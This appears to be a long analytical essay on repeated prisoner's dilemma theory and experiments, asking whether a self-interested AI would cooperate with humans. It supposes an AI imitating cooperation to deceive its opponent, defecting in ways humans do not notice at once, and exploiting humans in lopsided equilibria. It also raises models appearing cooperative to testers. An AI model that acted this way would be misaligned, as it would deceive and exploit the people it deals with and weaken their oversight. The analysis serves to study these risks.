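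Some of those premises are hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player must keep expecting the other to choose rationally even after seeing evidence to the contrary. After 98 rounds of mutual cooperation, both are supposed to be sure that the other will defect in round 99. A rational player might even profit from an early "irrational" move that makes the other player doubt its rationality and cooperate. Some philosophers conclude that the usual assumptions about rationality undermine themselves here.

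The standard model with a constant δ has no last possible round, since there is always some chance of another. One might object that every real relationship does have one. The encyclopedia gives the example of a shopkeeper who can't make more than one sale a second and won't live a thousand years, so he and his customer can both be sure of having fewer than a million million transactions. If both know this, backward induction could start from the million-millionth sale. The encyclopedia also mentions a refinement by Becker and Cudd that doesn't need a fixed limit, only a date after which the chance of continuing stays so low that defection is sure to be the better choice. In our table, that would be a date after which δ stays below 0.2 (own working). Both players would have to calculate the same date and know that the other had done so. An AI and an operator who has published the date on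 which he will switch it off might do this, though a shopkeeper and his customer won't.

Cooperation can unravel this way even when the players' aims aren't opposed. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes two agents that each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. Both care mainly about the overall quality, which is the lower of the two, but each gets a small bonus for choosing the lower quality. If both choose 100, each earns 111. An agent that drops to 90 earns 112, which gives the other a reason to drop to 80, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 11. Choosing 0 isn't dominant, because the best reply to 100 is 90.

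### When the players are slightly unsure of each other

A little doubt about the other player can be enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose that in the 100-round game you think the other side plays tit for tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. You could cooperate until it defects or the last round comes, and defect from then on. Compared with always defecting, this lowers your total payoff by 1 against a defector and raises it by 198 against tit for tat. It therefore has the higher expected payoff if q is above 1/199, or about half a per cent (own working).

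However, a rational opponent won't always defect if it knows you have this doubt. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) analyse this case in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, using two players called Row and Col. Col thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise Row is an ordinary self-interested player. If an ordinary Row ever departs from tit for tat, both players know that Row is ordinary, and backward induction leads them to defect for the rest of the game. By imitating tit for tat, Row maintains Col's doubt and continues to receive the rewards of cooperation. When many rounds remain, these rewards are worth more than a single successful betrayal.

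They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. If we leave aside equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, nobody defects until the game is near its end. With our payoffs, their formula guarantees cooperation as long as more than 6/q + 3 rounds remain (own working). If q is 1 per cent, cooperation is guaranteed in all but the last 603 rounds, whether the game has a thousand rounds or a million.

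For a game of only 100 rounds, the formula guarantees nothing unless q is above about 6 per cent. But Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although the players should defect only in the last round.

Yudkowsky anticipated this solution and asked what would happen if both players were superintelligences and neither saw a realistic chance that the other was stupid. Kreps and colleagues have a partial answer. Suppose Row is an ordinary player and Col knows it, but Row isn't sure that Col knows. Row then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Col, and Col pretends to be deceived because doing so benefits Col too. The same thing happens if Row knows that Col knows, but Col isn't sure that Row knows this, and so on with further layers of uncertainty. Cooperation breaks down only if Row's nature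 is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two superintelligences might come closer to common knowledge than any two people, particularly if they could inspect each other.

The kind of doubt matters. In a second model, each player suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until near the end is then an equilibrium, but only if both players have this suspicion. If everyone knows that one player has ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, both players defect throughout, however much the other might enjoy cooperating. So in a game with a known end, if an AI were known to be selfish, the humans' enjoyment of cooperation would benefit neither side. Even when both players have the suspicion, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because each player cooperates only if it expects the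 other to.

Uncertainty about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is enough to allow cooperation. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that limited memory can also block backward induction, because a program too simple to count the rounds can't identify the last one. This limit is not a safe basis for expecting an AI to cooperate, since the AI may be able to count the rounds.

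### How much future cooperation needs

With no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium without anybody being confused or mistaken. Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ), and a player who defects expects 5 now and 1 a round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

Below 0.5, no pair of strategies can produce mutual cooperation in every round as an equilibrium, because grim trigger already uses the harshest punishment available. Both players must meet the condition, so if humans look far ahead and the AI doesn't, the AI will defect.

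Players can sustain turn-taking at a lower δ than they need for steady cooperation. Suppose one defects while the other cooperates, they swap roles each round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up the 1 they would get by defecting, but gets 5 in the next round. The arrangement is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.25 (own working). Over a long game, each player averages about 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but a player gains only 1 immediately by breaking the pattern, compared with 2 by betraying a steady cooperator.

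Tit for tat needs a longer expected future than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, because it forgives a player who defects and then cooperates. Its next move depends only on the other player's last move, so that player is always about to meet either cooperation or defection. This leaves three patterns to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation. The table shows the expected total for each (own working).

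| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

At δ = 0.6, tit for tat deters constant defection but not alternation, in which the player defects for 5, cooperates for 0 in the next round, and then repeats the cycle. Alternation earns 5/(1 − δ²) in total. Cooperating in every round earns at least as much only if δ is 2/3 or more, so that is the threshold for two tit-for-tat players to be in equilibrium. Two unconditional cooperators (ALLC) are not in equilibrium at any δ, because the best reply to ALLC is to defect in every round.

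All these figures assume that a player notices a defection immediately. Conitzer notes that such models commonly assume this, and asks what happens when news of a defection takes time to spread through a network. He and Catherine Moon found a sharp boundary between complete cooperation and complete defection in experiments on random networks. In a two-player game, if an AI can defect for d rounds before humans notice and start to punish it, grim trigger deters it only if δ^d is at least 0.5. With ten unnoticed rounds, δ has to be at least 0.93, which means the game lasts about 15 rounds on average. With a hundred, δ has to be above 0.993, or about 145 rounds (own working). Better monitoring therefore makes it possible to deter defection in games with a shorter expected length.

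### Threats worth carrying out

An AI might also consider whether humans would carry out their threats. Suppose two players use tit for tat, δ is 0.9, and one of them defects once. Tit for tat requires the victim to copy the defection in the next round. If it does, the two will take turns exploiting each other forever, and the victim's payoffs from then on will be 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 26.3 in total. If it cooperates instead, it will get 3 in every round, worth 30. Retaliating is against the victim's interest, so an opponent who knows this may defect and expect forgiveness.

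The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says for this reason that tit for tat is, in general, not subgame-perfect. With our payoffs, it isn't subgame-perfect at any δ. Above 2/3, the victim of a defection does better to forgive than to retaliate, and below 2/3, tit for tat isn't an equilibrium at all. At exactly 2/3, it fails after a round in which both players have defected, because either would gain by cooperating (own working).

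Grim trigger passes the stricter test with one change, which is that a player also responds to its own defections. In Conitzer's version, a player cooperates until anyone, including itself, has defected, and then defects forever. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so defecting is its best reply. Without this change, a player who had just defected would go back to cooperating while the other player punished it, and would earn 0 instead of 1.

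Permanent punishment is a harsh response to one lapse, and a threat can be credible without being so severe. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe a strategy where both players punish any defection for a fixed number of rounds, then return to cooperating. If either player departs from the punishment, it restarts.

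In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing means defecting, and each round of it lowers a player's payoff by 2, from 3 to 1. One round is never enough to deter a defector who gains 2 immediately, because the loss comes later and counts for less. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Three rounds are enough from about 0.54 (own working). Humans could use a rule like this with an AI to deter defection without letting one error end cooperation for good.

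### The folk theorem and what it lets in

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version for players who discount future payoffs by a factor δ. For two players, it covers every pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the game's outcomes could produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. For each such pair, if δ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players those averages.

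The floor in our table is 1, as it was for Tennenholtz's programs, so the theorem covers every attainable pair of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1.

For this result to hold, the players must keep meeting with no known end and must see each other's past moves. Fudenberg and Maskin mention work showing that it may not carry over to players who see only outcomes that depend partly on chance. To reach the averages exactly, the players may also need a shared random signal, such as a coin toss they both see. Without one, they can get as close as they like if δ is high enough.

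With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition that lets the group reward punishers. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive the same payoff. Nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender equally, so the theorem fails. This could matter if several AI systems and several human institutions had to deter one another from defecting.

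Requiring threats to be credible rules out few payoffs here. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) gives conditions under which, when δ is above some threshold below 1, every average payoff that a Nash equilibrium can produce can also be achieved with credible threats.

People who hope that AI will cooperate can fairly cite the theorem as proof that selfishness and lasting cooperation are compatible, but it equally supports many other outcomes. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ, since nobody gains by cooperating with ALLD. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is also an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds.

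Some equilibria involve a lot of cooperation but are still unfair. Suppose humans cooperate in every round, while the AI alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. If either side deviates, both defect forever. The humans' payoffs are 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, averaging 1.5 in the long run, while the AI's are 3, 5, 3, 5 and so on, averaging 4.

The humans are most tempted to rebel in a round when the AI is due to cooperate, because they could take 5 instead of 3. From that round on, following the pattern is worth 3/(1 − δ²) to them, and rebelling is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Following the pattern is better once δ is above about 0.84, which means the game lasts a little over six rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, the totals are 15.8 and 14. The AI has even less reason to depart from the pattern, so the pattern is an equilibrium. The table compares it with some others (own working).

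| Pattern | Smallest δ | Humans' long-run average | AI's long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | any | 1 | 1 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both always cooperate | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Humans always cooperate, AI defects every third round | 0.74 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Humans always cooperate, AI defects every second round | 0.84 | 1.5 | 4 |

As δ approaches 1, the AI's share in such an equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to 4.33, with humans left barely above the 1 they would get from mutual defection. The roles can also be reversed, with humans exploiting the AI. A longer future can therefore help sustain exploitation as well as cooperation, because a player has more to lose by betraying the other, and the side with the worse deal also has more to lose by rebelling.

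Games with a known end have the same problem. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long two-player game with a fixed number of rounds, a slight doubt about the other player's rationality can support nearly any of the same payoffs. Which payoffs it supports depends on the kind of irrationality the players suspect. A suspicion that the AI might reciprocate out of habit can lead to mutual cooperation. But if humans suspect that the AI might insist on defecting every second round and never forgive a refusal to go along, a perfectly rational AI has a reason to behave that way.

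## Which of the many equilibria do people and AI agents reach?

The folk theorem shows which outcomes can last, but not which one the players will reach. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Sensible players will not necessarily settle on the equilibrium that is better for both of them, even when they can see which one it is. In our table, two cooperators earn three times as much as two defectors, and an AI can see that as easily as we can. But people in experiments often fail to reach the better equilibrium, and there is a good theoretical reason why they might.

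### Better for both, but riskier

Each player chooses only its own strategy, so the fact that both would be better off cooperating gives a player reason to cooperate only if the other will too. Whether a player should cooperate therefore depends on how much it trusts the other and how much it loses if that trust is misplaced.

Suppose two players each choose between grim trigger and ALLD, and δ is 0.55, just above the 0.5 at which grim trigger becomes an equilibrium. A player's expected totals are (own working):

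| | Other plays grim trigger | Other plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 6.67 | 1.22 |
| **ALLD** | 6.22 | 2.22 |

This is a stag hunt, with mutual grim trigger as the better equilibrium and mutual ALLD as the safer one. Playing ALLD against a grim-trigger player earns only 0.44 less than playing grim trigger would, while playing grim trigger against an ALLD player earns 1 less than playing ALLD would. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy expects 3.94 from grim trigger and 4.22 from ALLD, so it defects.

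John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such cases in 1988. In a game with two strategies and two symmetric equilibria, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its strategy is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. Neither term refers to dominant strategies, though a reader could easily mistake "cooperation is risk dominant" for a claim that cooperation is a dominant strategy.

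To find the δ at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, add up what each strategy earns against the two possible opponents:

grim trigger: 3/(1 − δ) + δ/(1 − δ) = (3 + δ)/(1 − δ)

ALLD: 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + 1/(1 − δ) = (6 − 4δ)/(1 − δ).

Grim trigger does at least as well if 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, which means δ is 0.6 or more (own working). So when δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium but defection is the safer choice. Tit for tat has the same threshold, because it earns the same as grim trigger against itself and against ALLD.

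Even odds are only a convention, and an AI would presumably use whatever odds it believed. Using grim trigger is worthwhile if the probability that the other player will use it exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 69 per cent at a δ of 0.55, 20 per cent at 0.75 and 6 per cent at 0.9 (own working). This makes a much better case for optimism than any claim about dominance, because an AI that expected a long relationship would have reason to try cooperating even if it thought humans would probably cheat.

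The trust needed also depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Lowering S from 0 to −10 doesn't change the minimum δ for grim trigger to be an equilibrium, which stays at 0.5 because S isn't part of that condition. But at a δ of 0.9, it raises the trust needed from 6 per cent to 41 per cent (own working). If one betrayal by an AI could do humans great damage, humans could reasonably refuse to cooperate even though mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and better for everyone.

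### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can create a repeated game with no known end by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette did this with 266 New York University students in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, cooperating with a defector earned 12, and mutual defection earned 25. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, and the probability of another round, δ, was 0.5 or 0.75. Each student played 23 to 77 repeated games under one combination of these values, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Students earned about $26 on average.

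In the table below, "trust needed" is the probability of meeting a grim-trigger player at which grim trigger and ALLD are equally good.

| δ | Reward | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Trust needed | Games that students opened by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No | – | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | 27% | 61% |
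| 0.75 | 48 | Yes | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in five of the six cases, but students opened most games with cooperation in only two of those five. The amount of trust that cooperation requires predicts the results better than whether it is an equilibrium, though not perfectly. The case that required the most trust produced slightly more cooperation than the case that required the second most.

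The groups moved further apart as the students gained experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, students opened with it 29 per cent of the time at first and under 6 per cent after 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Where it was both, the rate rose from 47 to 71 per cent, though in three of the nine sessions cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette also fitted a model of how the students learned and used it to simulate play far beyond the length of the experiment. With a δ of 0.5 and a reward of 48, simulated cooperation stayed at around 40 per cent, so more practice would probably not have raised it.

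In their first game, students with a δ of 0.75 were no more likely to open with cooperation than students with a δ of 0.5. The prospect of a longer game affected their choices only after they had played several games. This makes the results harder to apply to humans and a powerful AI, because humanity may not get a few dozen games to learn from.

Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and over 157,000 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016). By the seventh repeated game, subjects cooperated in the first round 49 per cent of the time when cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 per cent when it wasn't. When cooperation was risk dominant, the rate was 56 per cent, so 44 per cent of first-round choices were still defections.

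Their statistical estimates, applied to our payoffs, predict that by the fifteenth game people would open with cooperation about 43 per cent of the time at a δ of 0.5, 51 per cent at 0.6, 64 per cent at 0.75 and 75 per cent at 0.9 (own working). These figures are rough because the estimates are based on a smooth effect of δ, with no jump where cooperation becomes an equilibrium or becomes risk dominant.

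People also worry about being cheated, as a comparison of two games in the pooled data confirms. Both had a δ of 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. Rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, the first game had a temptation payoff of 3.67 and a sucker payoff of 0.33, and the second had 4 and −6. Cooperating was worthwhile in the first if a player saw at least a 5 per cent chance that the other would cooperate too, while the second required 35 per cent (own working). In the seventh repeated game that subjects played, 86 per cent opened with cooperation under the first set of payoffs and about a third did under the second.

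Luck also matters. Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner had done so, even though they were probably facing somebody new. They were also about six points more likely to do so if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five, although the length was random and didn't help predict the next game. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore settle into different habits because their first few games happened to go differently.

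Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with an uncertain end to games with a known end, keeping the expected length the same. People cooperated significantly more when the end was uncertain, as the theory predicts.

### Which strategies people use

An experimenter sees only the players' moves, and many strategies can produce the same moves. If two people cooperate in every round, the experimenter can't tell whether they would have punished a defection. To infer strategies, Dal Bó and Fréchette list plausible ones, allow for occasional mistakes, and estimate which mixture of them best explains everyone's choices.

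In their own experiment, ALLD (always defect) and tit for tat could account for 80 per cent of experienced play. ALLD's estimated share was 92 per cent where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. It fell to zero in the case most favourable to cooperation, where tit for tat had 56 per cent and unconditional cooperation 8 per cent. In the survey, ALLD, grim trigger and tit for tat made up most strategies in 15 of 17 sets of conditions. So when people cooperate, they mostly do so conditionally, as an equilibrium requires. They also often use tit for tat, even though its threat to retaliate is not always worth carrying out.

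Another way to find out people's strategies is to ask for them. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) had students set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Each probability had 101 settings, which allowed about ten billion strategies. About 30 per cent of students constructed tit for tat, grim trigger or ALLD exactly, and another 25 per cent came close. Most strategies involved some randomness, but students moved towards those three as they gained experience. ALLD remained popular even though δ was 0.95, which gives an average of 20 rounds.

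### Language models in the same game

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play these games if an experimenter describes the rules in a prompt and asks for a move. Akata and colleagues did this in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025. According to a summary in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 tended to keep defecting after the other player defected once, and it did not change how it played when δ changed.

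In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into tournaments with our payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of the six main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of two language models and ten standard programs such as tit for tat and grim trigger. A tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Before every move, a language model received the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after the round, and the moves so far. Its instructions were to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing C or D.

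The models came from OpenAI and Google. The table shows how often they cooperated; the older pair did not play in the shortest matches.

| Model | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

At a δ of 0.25, steady mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. Those matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most moves were opening moves, and the difference between the two models can't be mainly a reaction to how opponents had behaved.

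The extinction is weaker evidence because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main tournament only once, and their rule for copying successful strategies squared each strategy's score relative to the average, which exaggerates small differences. The two models' average scores were 2.21 and 2.17 points per move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also read the models' nearly 32,000 explanations and argue that the models really were reasoning about the horizon and their opponents. But a model could mention the horizon and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one example, Gemini is playing against a forgiving version of tit for tat with a δ of 0.75. Its explanation gives the 25 per cent chance that the game will end as a reason to prioritise short-term points, and it defects. If its previous move was also a defection, returning to cooperation would be worth about 9.3 points, compared with about 5.6 for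 defecting for the rest of the match. If its previous move was cooperation, continuing to cooperate would be worth 12 points, compared with 9.2 for defecting (own working).

### Does their play follow the incentives?

An AI that treated cooperation as a dominant strategy would cooperate with every opponent and at every horizon. We can test for this by varying the opponent and δ and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash fails this test because its cooperation depended on the horizon.

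However, passing the test doesn't show that cooperation is dominant. GPT-4o mini cooperated just as readily when cooperating was a mistake. The previous section showed that no strategy is best against every opponent unless the future counts for very little, in which case the best strategy is to defect. Constant cooperation is therefore evidence only of a habit, perhaps from the model's training.

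The test also has to account for how opponents play, because a model can change its moves without changing its strategy. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates with an opponent that cooperates and defects against one that defects. Opening moves are better evidence of a model's strategy, because the opponent hasn't done anything yet.

Other experiments suggest that many language models respond weakly to the horizon, or in the wrong direction. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, found that repeating a game had about the same effect whatever the value of δ. When models instead had information about each other's reputation, they cooperated more at lower values of δ, the opposite of what theory predicts. The models did respond to recent behaviour, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a player who had defected in the previous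 round.

Models also differ from people in how they treat strangers. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of their decisions with a fixed partner but in only 29 per cent when the experimenters shuffled partners. That makes sense, since a partner who moves on has less chance to reward or punish you. Among the models, Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 per cent with fixed partners to 50 per cent with shuffled ones.

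Not all AI is insensitive in this way. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2026 study by Kasberger and colleagues of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which moves earn the most. Cooperation in these programs depended on the same incentives as in people, though the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. In an earlier experiment by the same group, two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated a great deal but hardly responded to δ or to the reward for cooperating. The self-interested AI that the optimistic argument imagines might resemble the Q-learning programs more than GPT-3.5. If so, the friendliness of today's chatbots is poor evidence of how it would behave.

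### When people play against an AI

Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play seven repeated games against GPT-5.2, and another 54 play against each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.35 and risk dominant when δ is at least about 0.65 (own working), so the conditions favoured cooperation. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier games.

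When people couldn't talk to the AI, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. An estimated 40 per cent of them played ALLD (always defect), although GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of these games and mostly played tit for tat. Against a tit-for-tat player, a person who always defected would expect 105 points per game, and one who always cooperated would expect 150 (own working). So these people were getting the worse equilibrium even though the better one was available with this partner. Some of them learned, since mutual cooperation rose from 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

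Letting people chat with the AI before the first round raised their cooperation to 84 per cent. Talking didn't change the payoffs, so it must have changed people's expectations or their attitude to the AI. Chatting before every round added less than one more percentage point. The researchers ran the treatment without chat in Birmingham and the treatments with chat in Lancaster, so differences between the two groups of students could explain part of the increase, though the researchers don't expect this.

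Among people who chatted before every round, an estimated 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally with the AI, against 15 per cent with a human partner. With a human, the most common strategy was tit for tat, which nobody seems to have used with the AI. These estimates are uncertain, because when both sides keep cooperating there are few chances to see whether anyone would retaliate. People also carried out only about half of their threats to punish defection. GPT-5.2 didn't take advantage of this, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. But the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect, so an AI that played only for points would have had a reason to exploit these people.

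### What a prompt can and cannot test

GPT-5.2 doesn't behave as well in every game as it did in that experiment. In *CoopEval*, it was one of several models that often defected in the first round of two other social dilemmas, even when the game was repeated. One was a public-goods game, in which each player can contribute to a common pot or live off the contributions of others. This may be because the prisoner's dilemma is so widely discussed that a model's training data will include many texts recommending tit for tat. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because the mix of opponents and the random endings were new. But a model could remember the general advice to start by cooperating and follow it without analysing the particular match.

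The effect of a game's wording needs a separate test. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave all their models the same prompt, so their results allow comparisons between models but don't show how a different description of the game would have affected them. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated slightly less when they received more detailed information about other players' pasts, and the researchers acknowledge that the way they worded this information may have been the reason. A better test would change the story, the names of the moves and the order of the options while keeping the payoffs fixed, so that incentives couldn't explain any change in cooperation.

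Information missing from the prompt also affects how to interpret the results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a game with our payoffs in which models could send each other messages. They cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts when players know when the game will end. But the models weren't told when it would end, so their cooperation may have been consistent with theory. A later version corrected the mistake.

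The stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce. The students in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment earned about £15 each, including a £5 fee for turning up, while the language models earned nothing. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, points mattered to a model only to the extent that it followed an instruction to maximise them. A model that aims to be helpful, or to appear cooperative to the people testing it, may rank the four outcomes differently from the payoff table, in which case it isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma. To learn how an AI would treat humans when its own goals were at stake, an experimenter would need to know those goals and put them in the table instead of points.

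## Is reciprocal cooperation evolutionarily stable?

Over a long enough period, players copy one another, and strategies that earn more become more common. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1981 that tit for tat would survive this process because it was evolutionarily stable. Later work refuted the strict version of this claim, but a weaker version survives.

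### What Axelrod and Hamilton showed

Axelrod's condition, which he called collective stability, requires only that the established strategy be a best reply to itself. According to *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), for tit for tat to meet this condition, δ must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With our payoffs, the threshold is 2/3, as found earlier.

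Collective stability places no restriction on newcomers who tie with the established players. ALLC players tie with tit-for-tat players, so selection can't favour either, and the share of ALLC players rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift. The difference between the two strategies matters only when defectors arrive. These are the expected totals at a δ of 0.9 (own working):

| | Against tit for tat | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
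|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

If a share x of the population plays ALLC and the rest play tit for tat, the first few defectors earn 50x + 14(1 − x), or 14 + 36x. Everyone else earns about 30. Defectors therefore spread once x exceeds 16/36, or about 44 per cent. For other values of δ the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ), so a longer future (a higher δ) raises it, but never above one half (own working).

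Defectors can increase without taking over, however. In the replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection, a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. Suppose ALLC has drifted to 60 per cent when a few defectors arrive. They multiply until they are about a fifth of the population, but by then ALLC players are scarce and the defectors mostly meet tit-for-tat players, against whom they do badly. The defectors die out, leaving ALLC at about 26 per cent. Defectors take over only if ALLC has drifted above 8/9, or 89 per cent, before they arrive (own working). Occasional small invasions by defectors therefore protect tit for tat by keeping unconditional cooperators rare, and a population is in more danger after a long time without any defectors.

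### Newcomers who tie

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein found in 1984 that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. A strategy has to specify a move after every possible history, but most histories never occur. Changing the move after one that never occurs creates a different strategy that behaves in the same way. Newcomers who use it are called neutral because they earn the same as the established players, but the strict definition requires them to earn less.

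Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that this problem was serious enough to cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Newcomers who behave like everyone else do no harm by themselves, but Brembs describes a pair of newcomers that together unseat tit for tat. One is tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The other is suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

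When tit for tat meets suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round, the two take turns defecting for ever, and tit for tat earns 23.7 at a δ of 0.9. Tit for two tats overlooks the opening defection, so both sides cooperate from the second round on, and it earns 27 (own working). In a population of tit-for-tat players, selection alone would eliminate the suspicious players. But if mutation keeps reintroducing a few of them, tit for two tats earns slightly more than tit for tat and gradually replaces it, even without drift. The new population is easy to exploit, because tit for two tats never retaliates against a player who defects every other round. That player earns 40.5, instead of the 30 it would earn by always cooperating (own working).

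Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that every pure strategy, one that never randomises, is vulnerable to some combination of newcomers. According to Brembs, their proof applies when δ is above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With our payoffs, that threshold is 1/3. In 1994, Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that randomise.

### What weaker stability remains

Some biologists were therefore calling tit for tat evolutionarily stable while others had proved that no strategy was. Bendor and Swistak set out to resolve the conflict in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (1995). The two sides had used different definitions of stability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* lists side by side. All of the definitions require that no newcomer earn more against the established players than those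 players earn against each other. They differ in what they require when a newcomer earns exactly as much.

| Definition | Requirement for a newcomer who ties | Which strategies meet it when δ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | None | Many, including tit for tat and ALLD |
| Maynard Smith | It earns less against its own kind than the established players earn against it | None |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | It earns no more than the established players against any third strategy | None |
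| Bendor and Swistak | It earns no more against its own kind than the established players earn against it | Many, including tit for tat and ALLD |

Bendor and Swistak's condition is usually called neutral stability. Under the replicator dynamics, it means that a small enough group of newcomers, even one using several strategies, can't drive the established players to extinction. But the newcomers may survive alongside them, as ALLC players do in a population of tit-for-tat players.

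Neutral stability does not favour cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neutrally stable strategies can support any level of cooperation, from none to complete, if δ is high enough. This is the evolutionary version of the folk theorem's problem.

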